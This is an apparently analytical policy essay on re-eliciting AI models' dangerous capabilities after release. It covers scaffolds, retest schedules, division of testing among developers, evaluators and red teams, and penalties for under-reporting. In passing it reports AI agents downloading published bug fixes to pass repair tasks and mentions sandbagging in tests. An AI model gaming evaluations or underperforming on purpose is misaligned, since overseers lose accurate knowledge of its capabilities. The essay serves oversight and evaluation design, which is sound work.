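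Retesting a released product with the same method is not enough. The EPA's checks on cars in use missed Volkswagen's software because they repeated a test that the cars could recognise. Likewise, repeating an old AI evaluation may show that the model has changed, but not that the original set-up was weak. A retest should therefore include tasks or scaffolds that the developer has not seen.

### Where re-measurement falls short

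In Gujarat, the auditor and the engineering college used the same technology to measure the same pollutants. Pollution varies from day to day, but an honest auditor who followed the procedure should usually have got a reading close to the college's. An honest AI evaluator can follow every step and still miss a capability because nobody on the team thought of a better scaffold.

Suppose one evaluator reports a success rate of 30% and a second reaches 50% on the same tasks. The second may have been more skilled, so the difference does not show that the first lied. Regulators would have to judge the first evaluator's honesty from its logs.

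Agreement between two evaluation teams is less reassuring than agreement between two pollution readings. Suppose each team has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous capability that the model has. If their results are independent, both will miss it 16% of the time ($0.4^2$). If they use the same methods and always succeed or fail together, both will miss it 40% of the time, and the second test adds nothing. The second team should therefore use mostly different methods from the first.

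An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's would discourage AI evaluation teams from using different set-ups. Gujarat rewarded auditors whose readings matched the repeat reading, so evaluators paid the same way would have a reason to copy the set-ups they expected the second team to use. It would be better to pay the second team a bonus if it gets a higher score than the first and reviewers confirm it, and to penalise the first team only if its logs contain evidence that it hid results or did not do the agreed work.

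## Repeating elicitation after release

A capability test can be sound on the day of release and out of date six months later, even if nobody has changed the model's weights. A safety decision depends on $C_A$, the most that a particular adversary can get out of the model, and that adversary gains new set-ups over time. If $S_A(t)$ is the collection of set-ups within reach $t$ months after release, then

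$$C_A(t) = \max_{s \in S_A(t)} c(s).$$

A model's maximum capability rises whenever a new set-up outperforms all earlier ones. After release, users build better scaffolds, falling prices let the same budget pay for longer runs, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further.

### How much a new scaffold adds

A model's score can vary widely with the scaffold around it. Riegler and colleagues report that one fixed model solved between about 20% and 80% of the same 89 command-line tasks, depending on which publicly ranked scaffold it used. The result comes from research on AgentFlow, a 2026 system that searches automatically for better scaffolds.

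Most of that range lies among the weaker scaffolds. *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists scores from 65.6% to 84.3% for the ten best scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.6, with AgentFlow's own scaffold scoring highest. A tester who had used the tenth-best scaffold would have missed about 19 points rather than 60.

With an open-weight model, AgentFlow also found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed them all. The search used 192 GPUs for seven days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours, which a state or a rich company could afford but a lone criminal could not.

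A model's scores on this benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, often differ widely between scaffolds. For 20 models that had each been run with at least three scaffolds, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, found a median gap of 13.6 points between a model's best and worst results. These results are leaderboard entries that can also differ in prompts and budgets, so the scaffold may not account for the whole gap.

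Better-controlled experiments show that improving a scaffold takes little human skill, because a program can do it. *Self-Harness* (2026) kept each model fixed and let an automated process revise its scaffold. The score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, rose from 18.0% to 36.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It also rose from 23.8% to 38.1% on the tasks held back from the revision process, so the improvement was not limited to the tasks used to revise the scaffold.

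### Why many new scaffolds add nothing

Most of these comparisons don't show how much scores vary when the same test is repeated. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three popular coding scaffolds and repeated runs without changing anything. On their larger set of tasks, they could show that eight of twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points. On the hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed about as many results as repeating a run did.

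They did find exceptions. With one model, the scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds, but with another model it scored 14 points higher than one of them. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that the best scaffold depended on the model, with an 18-point gap between two scaffolds on one MiniMax model. A scaffold that didn't improve an older model's score may therefore greatly improve a newer one's.

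Routine updates seem to matter less. Liu and Han cite research in which 35 successive releases of one scaffold did not significantly improve a fixed model's performance but nearly doubled its token use. METR's 2024 attempt to improve GPT-4 from outside OpenAI also produced a gain too small to be statistically significant.

Results for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, help reconcile these findings. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) tested ten new scaffolds for it on command-line tasks, and none beat the starting score of 70.8%. But when *ChainAgent* (2026) gave the same model a scaffold designed to find flaws in web applications, the model found 136, compared with 58 when it used Codex, OpenAI's general coding scaffold. ChainAgent's developers ran that comparison themselves, so they may have tuned their scaffold more carefully. Still, an AI developer that tracked only general benchmarks would have concluded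 that new scaffolds no longer improved this model, and missed a large gain in a dangerous skill.

### Cheaper inference and further training

A fall in prices has the same effect as giving the adversary more money. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test of finding and fixing software flaws, normally allows $10 per task. Without that cap, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the final stage rose from 15.7% to 26.2% with the same scaffold. Once prices fall far enough, an attacker with $10 per task will get the higher score.

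Further training is also cheap compared with building a model. An early attempt to measure such gains was Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They asked how much more computation a developer would have needed in the original training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computation $C_0$ performs as well after an enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with $C_1$, the compute-equivalent gain is

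$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C_1}{C_0}.$$

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) surveys tools, prompts, scaffolds and training methods that can improve a model after its initial training. Most of them improved benchmark performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

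These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers, and a high value can mean that more training would barely have helped on that benchmark. The measure also works poorly for agents, because a model without a scaffold often can't attempt agent tasks. But the researchers' advice to treat scores as lower bounds and add a safety margin still holds.

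### A small model in a hand-built pipeline

Riegler and colleagues examined an extreme case in their second experiment. They wrote a program of about 550 lines, planted nine security flaws in it, and searched for them with copies of a 1.2-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a laptop.

The full pipeline combined the model with conventional security tools. One searched the code for suspicious patterns. Another ran the program on inputs that the researchers had written to make it fail, while a memory checker monitored it for crashes. The pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

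The researchers then removed the hand-built parts and made the model write its own inputs. None of those inputs triggered a planted flaw, so the model scored 0 out of 9. It pointed to the vulnerable line of code for two flaws but correctly named the type of only one.

The result of 9 out of 9 is weak evidence of how the pipeline would do on other software, because the researchers had improved it over five versions against the same nine flaws. They used only one small program and one size of model, so they couldn't tell whether a larger model would have needed the pipeline. An earlier version had appeared to find every flaw because it was reading the answers from comments in the code.

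The experiment also gives little reason to restrict the model. The pipeline's one success credited to the model was a flaw that a conventional search also found, so the other tools might have found all nine flaws without it. Running the pipeline without the model would have shown whether they could. Anyone who retests a model after a new scaffold appears should include that comparison where possible, because withholding a model does little good if the tools around it provide the dangerous capability.

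### Whether scaffold builders should have to test

Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever controls a system and can foresee what it will do should be responsible for assessing its capabilities. The developer of a small model could hardly have predicted the nine-flaw pipeline, but the pipeline's builders knew what they had added and could measure the effect. On this view, someone who builds a powerful scaffold should have to find out what it enables.

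European law already applies similar reasoning to other products. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that builds someone else's software into its product must check that software and is responsible for the finished product's security. The AI Act likewise treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system as its provider, the role with the main duties.

The AI Act's roles of provider, deployer, distributor and importer fit a scaffold builder badly. The duties usually begin when a company puts a system on the market or into service, and a security firm may build a scaffold only for its own tests and never do either. The rule about modification applies to an existing high-risk system, but the builder may have started with a general-purpose model, and the duties for those models fall on the model's developer.

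The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. A scaffold uses no training computation, so it cannot reach that threshold, however much it improves the model.

Most fine-tuning would also fall below the guideline's one-third threshold. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. A third of that is nearly $17 million, while fine-tuning that used less than 1% of the original computation would cost under $500,000. The guideline is a reasonable way to spare small companies from rules meant for large developers, but it measures the effort behind a modification rather than its effect on what the model can do.

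In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) are more cautious about extending duties to these companies. They point out that the people who modify models are numerous and varied, and may lack the information about the original model that they would need to test it properly. They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer, then regulating those who modify models only if they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

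### Two objections to a duty on scaffold builders

One objection is that attackers won't comply, since a criminal group that builds a good hacking scaffold won't report it. Riegler and colleagues accept this and intend the duty for people who report or rely on capability figures, such as evaluators, security companies and buyers. The duty would make those figures more accurate, but access limits would still be needed against attackers.

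That answer is fair, but it leaves the most dangerous scaffolds outside the duty, so other testers have to try to match what attackers build. A duty on legitimate builders could help those testers. Designing an effective scaffold can take months of expert work, but once someone publishes it, people with much less skill can use it. A builder who tests before publishing can warn the model's developer in time to respond.

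The other objection is that only a model's provider can see how people use it across the whole service, while a scaffold builder sees at most its own customers' use. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and limit features or access when someone finds a dangerous enhancement. They thought monitoring might reduce the need for a large safety margin.

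There is good reason for the provider to have a continuing duty to elicit capability after release, but it shouldn't carry that duty alone. A provider may see thousands of requests without understanding the scaffold that produced them, and an attacker can spread the work over several accounts or companies. The scaffold's builder understands it but can't see who else uses the same method. The provider needs a way to receive results from builders, and should publish the set-ups it tested so that builders can tell when they have exceeded its score.

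### Models behind an interface and models with open weights

When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can still act on the results of a retest. It can add filters, remove a tool, stop offering fine-tuning, restrict the model to approved customers or withdraw it. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed that a developer can cut off access to a closed model quickly.

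Because a developer can't recall published weights, Riegler and colleagues want the full elicitation effort, including further training, to come before an open release. OpenAI followed this order when it tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, although it tested only the training methods and scaffolds available in 2025.

An open release also needs a much larger safety margin, because the margin must cover improvements over the model's useful life. Suppose a model's score on a dangerous task rises by 2 points a month and attackers might use it for two years. The developer should expect a gain of 48 points, so if the threshold is 50, the model could score no more than 2 at release. A closed model could start much higher if the developer kept testing it and could restrict it in time.

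Two years of steady gains is a pessimistic assumption. Scaffold improvements may run out, as they seemed to for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on command-line tasks, and other models may overtake the old one. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the institute's simulated network attack, less than three weeks after reporting the same of Claude Mythos Preview. If attackers can already get a stronger model, an old one adds little to the danger. But a developer that relies on this argument assumes that someone else will have released a dangerous model first.

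Retesting an open model after release can still warn defenders, show which attacks have become easier and improve the forecast for the developer's next release.

### A retesting schedule

For a closed model, the developer can work backwards from the date when it expects the model to cross the threshold. Let $m_0$ be the score at release, $\theta$ the threshold, $r$ the gain in points per month and $L$ the number of months needed to build stronger safeguards. The model crosses the threshold after

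$$T = \frac{\theta - m_0}{r}$$

months, and the developer must finish retesting by month $T - L$.

A hypothetical model that scores 30 against a threshold of 50 and gains 2 points a month will cross the threshold after $(50 - 30)/2 = 10$ months. If safeguards take 3 months to build, the developer must finish the retest by month 7. If the retest takes a month, it must start by month 6. Finishing the retest in month 10 would leave the model above the threshold without safeguards for three months.

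The schedule depends heavily on the rate of improvement, which nobody knows well. Eli and Joel, who worked on risk assessment for SaferAI, tried to extend Davidson and colleagues' work to estimate how enhancements add up over time. They concluded that the data were insufficient and that researchers needed to run experiments, particularly on dangerous capabilities.

| Gain per month | Model crosses the threshold | Retest must be finished by |
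|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Month 20 | Month 17 |
| 2 points | Month 10 | Month 7 |
| 4 points | Month 5 | Month 2 |
| 8 points | Halfway through month 3 | Before release |

The EU Code's normal six-month interval between report updates would be short enough in the 2-point case, but in the 4-point case the model would cross the threshold a month before the first update. The first retest should therefore come early, to check the assumed rate while there is still time to act.

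Small gains are hard to measure, however. Liu and Han cite ten runs of the same coding set-up, with scores that differed by up to 6 points, as much as the model in the example would gain in three months. They estimate that a comparison using 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference about four times in five, while one using 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. A retest should repeat the original set-up alongside the new one, with enough tasks to distinguish improvement from chance.

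### How one new scaffold breaks the schedule

Improvements may not arrive at a steady 2 points a month. Suppose that in month 4, when the model should score 38, someone publishes a scaffold that adds 13.6 points, the median gap between the best and worst scaffolds in the Terminal-Bench survey. The score jumps to 51.6, crossing the threshold six months early and three months before the planned retest. Even if the developer notices at once and starts building safeguards, the safeguards won't be ready until month 7. Until then, the developer has to restrict access or accept the risk.

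A safety margin can allow for such a jump. If $J$ is the largest sudden gain the developer wants to be ready for, it should start building safeguards when the score reaches

$$\theta - rL - J.$$

With a jump of 13.6 points, work would start at a score of $50 - 6 - 13.6 = 30.4$. The model in the example would reach that score within a week of release, so the developer should prepare the safeguards before release. A developer that has already tested several strong scaffolds could justify a smaller allowance. With a jump of 5 points, work would start at a score of 39, about four and a half months after release. Good elicitation before release gives the developer more time later because it leaves less for others to discover.

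### Events that should prompt a new test

A schedule has to include early retests when circumstances change. The following events would each give a developer reason to doubt its last result.

| Event | What to test first |
|---|---|
| A new scaffold clearly beats the ones in the last test, especially on a dangerous skill | The dangerous tasks, with that scaffold |
| Prices fall enough for the named adversary to buy twice as many tokens | Tasks on which the score was still rising when the budget ran out |
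| The developer adds a tool, a longer context window, more memory or fine-tuning | Tasks that the model had failed for lack of that feature |
| Someone publishes a further-trained version, or a method or data for making one | That version, or a new one made by the same method |
| Someone steals or leaks the weights | Any fine-tuning that the last test left out |
| Monitoring, a red team or a real incident reveals an ability that the test missed | The same ability on related tasks |
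| Reviewers find a broken tool, a faulty helpful-only model or signs of sandbagging in the old test | Every result that the fault could have affected |
| The planned date arrives | The original set-up and the best new ones |

A new scaffold version shouldn't by itself trigger a full test. Liu and Han note that popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day, so a developer that responded to each one would never stop testing. It can instead run a small set of dangerous tasks regularly with the leading scaffolds, and start a full test when the score rises by more than the normal variation between repeat runs. The EU Code has a similar arrangement before release, in which developers run lighter tests at chosen trigger points ahead of the full assessment, according to Gilbert + Tobin.

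Someone also has to check where an apparent gain came from. When Liu and Han first let agents use the web, in 71% of their attempts DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair.

The test tasks can also become too easy, as METR's did for Claude Mythos 5. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports a score of 87.64% for Claude Opus 5.5 with a standard scaffold, so a new scaffold could add at most about 12 points. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models. A developer whose dangerous-capability tests become this easy needs harder tasks before it retests.

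## Dividing the work among the three parties

The developer is best able to elicit a model's maximum capability but has the most to lose from a high score. Most outsiders have less to lose but lack the means to elicit it as well. Several groups have proposed ways to divide the work, and they disagree mainly about how much access developers will give, whether governments can hire enough skilled testers, and whom to trust with the final judgement.

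### Sorting testers by ability, then by suitability

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper from the Oxford Martin School, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) consider four ways to produce a test. A government institute can write it alone, write it with hired experts, fund third parties to write it, or leave it to the AI company.

The paper mentions nine criteria for choosing between these but describes only eight. Four concern the risk: the expertise it requires, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent the test is, and how strongly the test's authors want to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: the access it needs, its cost, the technical skill it requires, and how easily someone else can verify it.

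Decision-makers first rule out any candidate that lacks the skill, clearance, money or access the work requires. They then ask which of the remaining candidates would be quickest and which are independent enough given the stakes. A company with a conflict of interest can remain a candidate if a public body could tell whether its test works.

Thurnherr and colleagues choose government institutes to test whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the work may need classified information and extensive access to the model. For tests of whether a model helps novices by explaining public information, they would fund several outside groups and possibly require companies to write tests too. They would do the same for tests of cyber misuse in which the testers only send prompts and read answers.

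The criteria are a useful checklist, but they are unweighted, so two officials could apply them to the same test and choose different people. They also concern who writes a test, and elicitation is harder to assign that way. As Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge, eliciting a capability by hand can take repeated work on one model, so the writer may need as much access as the person who runs the test. A developer that refuses access could then get the job because nobody else can do it. It would be better to decide who should do the work and then require the developer to give them access.

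### Public testers or private auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes in risky industries, mostly in the United States. Public bodies did more of the auditing where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government oversees the auditors.

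Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should participate directly in safety-critical AI tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could do the simpler tests under public oversight. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this. The study describes how governments divide such work but does not measure which division works best.

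In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose leaving most of the work to private auditors. They doubt that most governments can hire and retain enough specialists or keep up with the industry, and they don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight. A non-profit body with government-approved standards would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as an American board oversees the auditors of listed companies.

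Their proposal has four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level typically takes a few weeks and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. It relies heavily on what the company tells auditors and cannot detect capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation. An audit at the second level, in which auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests and look for sandbagging, takes months and costs $1 million or more. Brundage and colleagues call these estimates very uncertain. They recommend the lowest level as a minimum for all frontier developers, but they describe it as too weak for a model near a capability threshold.

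Both papers give the state the final say on standards, so they disagree mainly about hiring. The answer may differ by country, since Brundage and colleagues put the UK's institute at over 100 technical staff and say that its American counterpart has far fewer resources. The agreement between the papers is not fully independent, because Robert Trager co-wrote both, as well as the Oxford Martin paper. Several of Brundage's co-authors also work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business from an auditing requirement.

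### Leaving the lead with developers, or giving it to the state

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), its member companies assess capabilities with their own teams and decide when to involve outsiders. The Forum points out that few outsiders can test models rigorously, that repeating tests takes time and computing power, and that an exact repeat may expose trade secrets.

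The Forum considers repeating a test especially valuable when the developer's result falls just below a threshold. This approach assumes the developer's score is roughly right. If poor elicitation has put the score far below the threshold, nobody will think the result is close enough to check, and an exact repeat would only reproduce the low score.

OpenAI's preferred system also has outsiders check developers' work, but against shared standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that the company helped found the Appia Foundation to turn international standards into practical criteria for such checks. OpenAI also wants a stronger federal testing centre. The system could work if the standards require rigorous elicitation, so outsiders should watch how much developers influence the wording.

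*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) gives the main responsibility for each kind of test to whoever is best placed to do it. It also includes companies that build applications on a model and may have data on how customers use it. The other proposals mostly leave these companies out.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) would leave testing with developers but require them to state and justify their assumptions, including that their elicitation was adequate. Regulators would halt development if a developer could not do this, and would not need to elicit a higher score themselves first. But the paper also argues that many of these assumptions cannot be well justified at present, so a strict regulator might have to stop most frontier development.

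*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US bills that would let the federal government evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. Separately, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The power to block models is valuable, but officials who see only the developer's scores will still approve a dangerous model if those scores understate its capabilities.

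### Who would do each job

The table shows who does each of the four jobs under three arrangements. The mixed arrangement keeps the developer's own testing as the first step, and takes the idea of public standards from Stein and colleagues and the idea of outside testers from Brundage and colleagues.

| Job | Developer-led | Evaluator-led | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The developer, in its own framework | The evaluator or a public body | A public body, before testing starts |
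| Eliciting | The developer; outsiders repeat selected tests | The evaluator, with technical help from the developer | The developer, then an evaluator, then a red team, each starting from the best set-up so far |
| Paying | The developer | A central fund, a government or donors | The developer pays for its own tests and contributes to a fund for the others |
| Judging | The developer's managers or board | The evaluator or a public body | A public panel that did none of the testing |
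| Main way it fails | The developer stops early because a higher score would cost it money | The evaluator lacks time, access or knowledge of the model | Each team relies on the next to find what it missed, and the decision comes late |

Publishing each team's score separately would reduce the main danger of the mixed arrangement, because it would reveal a team that made little effort. Where no law creates a public panel, a developer could set up much the same arrangement by contract, with an outside arbitrator as the judge.

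### A model just below its threshold

Suppose a developer wants to release a closed model, and the cyber threshold is a 60% success rate on a set of hacking tasks. A public body has named a skilled criminal group as the adversary and set the scoring rules. The developer tests the model and reports 41%, which appears to be safely below the threshold.

An independent evaluator starts from the developer's set-up, switches to a helpful-only model, improves the scaffold and reaches 52%. An adversarial team then takes over the evaluator's set-up, works within a fixed budget that matches the criminal group's, and reaches 57%. It also uses the helpful-only model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends giving red teams models like this, which need no jailbreaking, and letting them add tools or fine-tune.

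The panel takes the highest valid score and adds a safety margin equal to the last team's gain:

$$\max(41, 52, 57) + (57 - 52) = 62.$$

The result is above 60%, so the model counts as having crossed the threshold even though no team measured a score that high. The developer must strengthen its safeguards before release.

The margin is a rough guess at how much further teams would add. The evaluator added 11 points and the red team 5. If each later gain were 5/11 of the one before it, later teams would together add about 4.2 points and bring the score to 61.2. Two gains are too few to establish this pattern, but the simple rule and the calculation lead to the same decision here.

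Developers already use margins of other kinds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes buffers measured in months or in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that accounts for better methods. A margin in points is easier for outsiders to check because it comes from the test scores.

A serious weakness of the rule is that it rewards a poor final team. If the red team had found nothing new, the highest score would have been 52% and the margin zero, so the model would have passed easily. The developer could also ask for a fourth team after seeing the 57%. If that team found nothing, the margin would fall to zero and the model would pass at 57%. The public body should therefore fix the number of teams in advance and set a minimum margin, say 5 points.

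Chance also affects the scores. With 100 independent tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 57% has a standard error of about 5 points, as large as the red team's gain. The panel should rerun the best set-ups on fresh tasks and use those scores. If the red team's set-up then scored 54%, adding the minimum margin would bring the total to 59%, and the model would pass.

### What the 11-point gap says about the developer

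The evaluator knew the model less well than the developer but still got a score 11 points higher from it. The gap is a good reason to look into the developer's work, but it alone cannot show whether the developer was careless, unlucky or dishonest.

The panel can learn more by running the developer's original set-up on the helpful-only model. If the model scores 49%, about 8 of the 11 points come from refusals, which the developer could have removed itself. The other 3 come from the evaluator's scaffold, which the developer may not have thought of. OpenAI calls "avoidable under-elicitation" a failure of measurement, and the 8 points from refusals fit that description much better than the 3 from the scaffold.

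If the logs contain an earlier run that scored 50%, the developer had a higher result and left it out. If they show that the score was still rising when testing stopped, the developer should at least have called 41% a lower bound. The red team's result was 16 points above the developer's, but it built on two other teams' work, so the 11-point gap is the fairer measure of the developer's effort.

### Putting a price on the gap

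A penalty could make weak testing unprofitable. Let $V$ be what the developer gains if a dangerous capability goes unnoticed, $q$ the chance that outsiders find it anyway, and $L$ the penalty if they do. Leaving aside the cost of the tests, the developer's expected gain from testing weakly is

$$(1-q)V - qL,$$

and this falls to zero when

$$L = \frac{1-q}{q}\,V.$$

This reasoning follows *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which models AI agents that submit misleading reports. In the earlier example, finding the capability cost the developer $200 million in delay. If outsiders had a 60% chance of finding it, the penalty would have to be at least $133 million. If safeguards were ready and the delay cost only $20 million, a penalty of about $13 million would be enough. With the $200 million delay, raising the outsiders' chance to 90% would cut the required penalty from $133 million to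 about $22 million, so better outside testing can replace much of the fine.

*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) derives a higher penalty for a similar problem, equal to the gain divided by the chance of detection, or $333 million here. In that model, those who misreport keep their gain even when caught. Under the mixed arrangement, a developer loses the benefit of its low score as soon as outsiders find a higher one, so a smaller penalty is enough. The paper also proves that no finite penalty works if the chance of detection is zero.

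The panel could ignore the first 3 points of any gap, to allow for chance and honest differences in skill, and charge for the rest. To collect $13 million for an 11-point gap, it would have to charge about $1.7 million for each point above the third. The state laws described earlier set much smaller fines and do not tie them to a gap.

A developer can narrow the gap by making the evaluator's score worse. It could supply a faulty helpful-only model, limit the evaluator's computing power or withhold a useful technique. The developer should have to file its score and hand over its best set-up before the evaluator begins, and the panel should treat an unjustified refusal of access as a large gap. A bonus for a small gap, such as a refund from the testing fund, could encourage the same interference and would also pay developers for getting a weak evaluator. Any such bonus should be small and conditional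 on full cooperation.

Regulators without the power to fine could adjust a developer's later scores by the gap between its own result and the outside tester's. The developer in the example would have to add 11 points to its scores on minor updates until a new outside test found a smaller gap. If it reported 50% on an update, the score would count as 61% and the update would need a full test. The developer would then save time on later releases by testing its models more thoroughly.

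### Cost, delay and small developers

If outside testing costs about as much as an audit at Brundage and colleagues' second level, the price is about $1 million, which is little compared with a $200 million delay. The developer may care more about the time. If the evaluator has 20 business days, the red team 10 and the panel 5, the process adds seven weeks. Running the two outside teams at the same time would save two weeks, but the red team could no longer build on the evaluator's set-up, and its gain would no longer measure how much each further effort adds. A better way to save time is to start testing on a late snapshot of the model and rerun the best set-ups on the final version.

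A start-up may be unable to afford any of this. Brundage and colleagues warn that small companies might give up on launching products if they lack the capacity for even a low-level audit. Contributions to the fund could rise with revenue, so that small companies pay little or nothing. Their models should still be tested, because a small company can fine-tune someone else's open-weight model into something dangerous.

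Insurers are another possible source of money. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have good financial reasons to want accurate risk estimates, but think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deep uncertainties of developing frontier models. An insurer that excludes catastrophic losses has little reason to pay for finding a catastrophic capability.

### Collusion and false alarms

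Random assignment and payment from a central fund would weaken the evaluator's reasons to please the developer. The two outside teams could still collude. If the red team earns a bonus for beating the evaluator, the evaluator could hold back a good scaffold, pass it privately to the red team and share the bonus. Logs would help the panel notice if the evaluator dropped a promising approach without explanation. Keeping the teams' identities secret would help less, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on such evaluations.

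Paying for higher scores also tempts testers to count doubtful successes, tune their set-ups to the test tasks or spend more than the adversary could, so most of their pay should be a fixed fee. The panel should pay a bonus only after its own staff reproduce the gain on fresh tasks within the adversary's budget. The same rerun would catch an exaggerated score from an evaluator that hopes an alarming result will attract donations. A score that is too low is harder to correct, because nobody knows which set-up to try next.

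### When the parties disagree

The developer may argue that some of the red team's successes were invalid, or that no criminal group could afford its methods. The panel can settle the first objection by rerunning the attempts and having experts read the results, and the second by pricing the tokens, equipment and labour. It is too late for the developer to object that 60% is too low a threshold, because the parties should argue about that before the tests, when nobody knows which threshold would suit them.

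Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors and respond to draft findings, with arbitration for unresolved disputes. If the company refuses access without good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion. The model should stay restricted during a dispute. The panel should decide quickly, perhaps within ten business days, so that an unfounded objection cannot delay a release for long, and it should publish its reasons. Under a private contract, the developer's managers must not be able to overrule the arbitrator, because they would then be judging their own tests again.

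### Stakes and open weights

Not every model needs three teams. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold. Past gaps between the developer's results and outsiders' results can show how far is enough. In the example, outsiders scored 16 points higher than the developer and the panel added a margin of 5, so a later model for which the developer reports less than 39% ($60 - 16 - 5$) could skip the full process. A developer that knows the cut-off has a reason to report a score just below it, so the public body should also pick some lower-scoring models at random for full testing.

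When the stakes are highest, the government may have to do more of the elicitation itself, because few private testers can work with classified information about weapons and a mistake could kill many people. The developer should still test first and share its set-up, since government scientists who are experts on pathogens may know little about the model.

With a closed model, the developer can offer a restricted version to a few trusted customers while the red team finishes, then widen access if the result allows. An open release can't be staged this way, so all three teams should finish beforehand, and the panel should add the larger margin that open weights need. Thurnherr and colleagues note that some closed models may also need testing as if they were open, because their weights could leak. That makes sense for any model whose named adversary could plausibly steal the weights.
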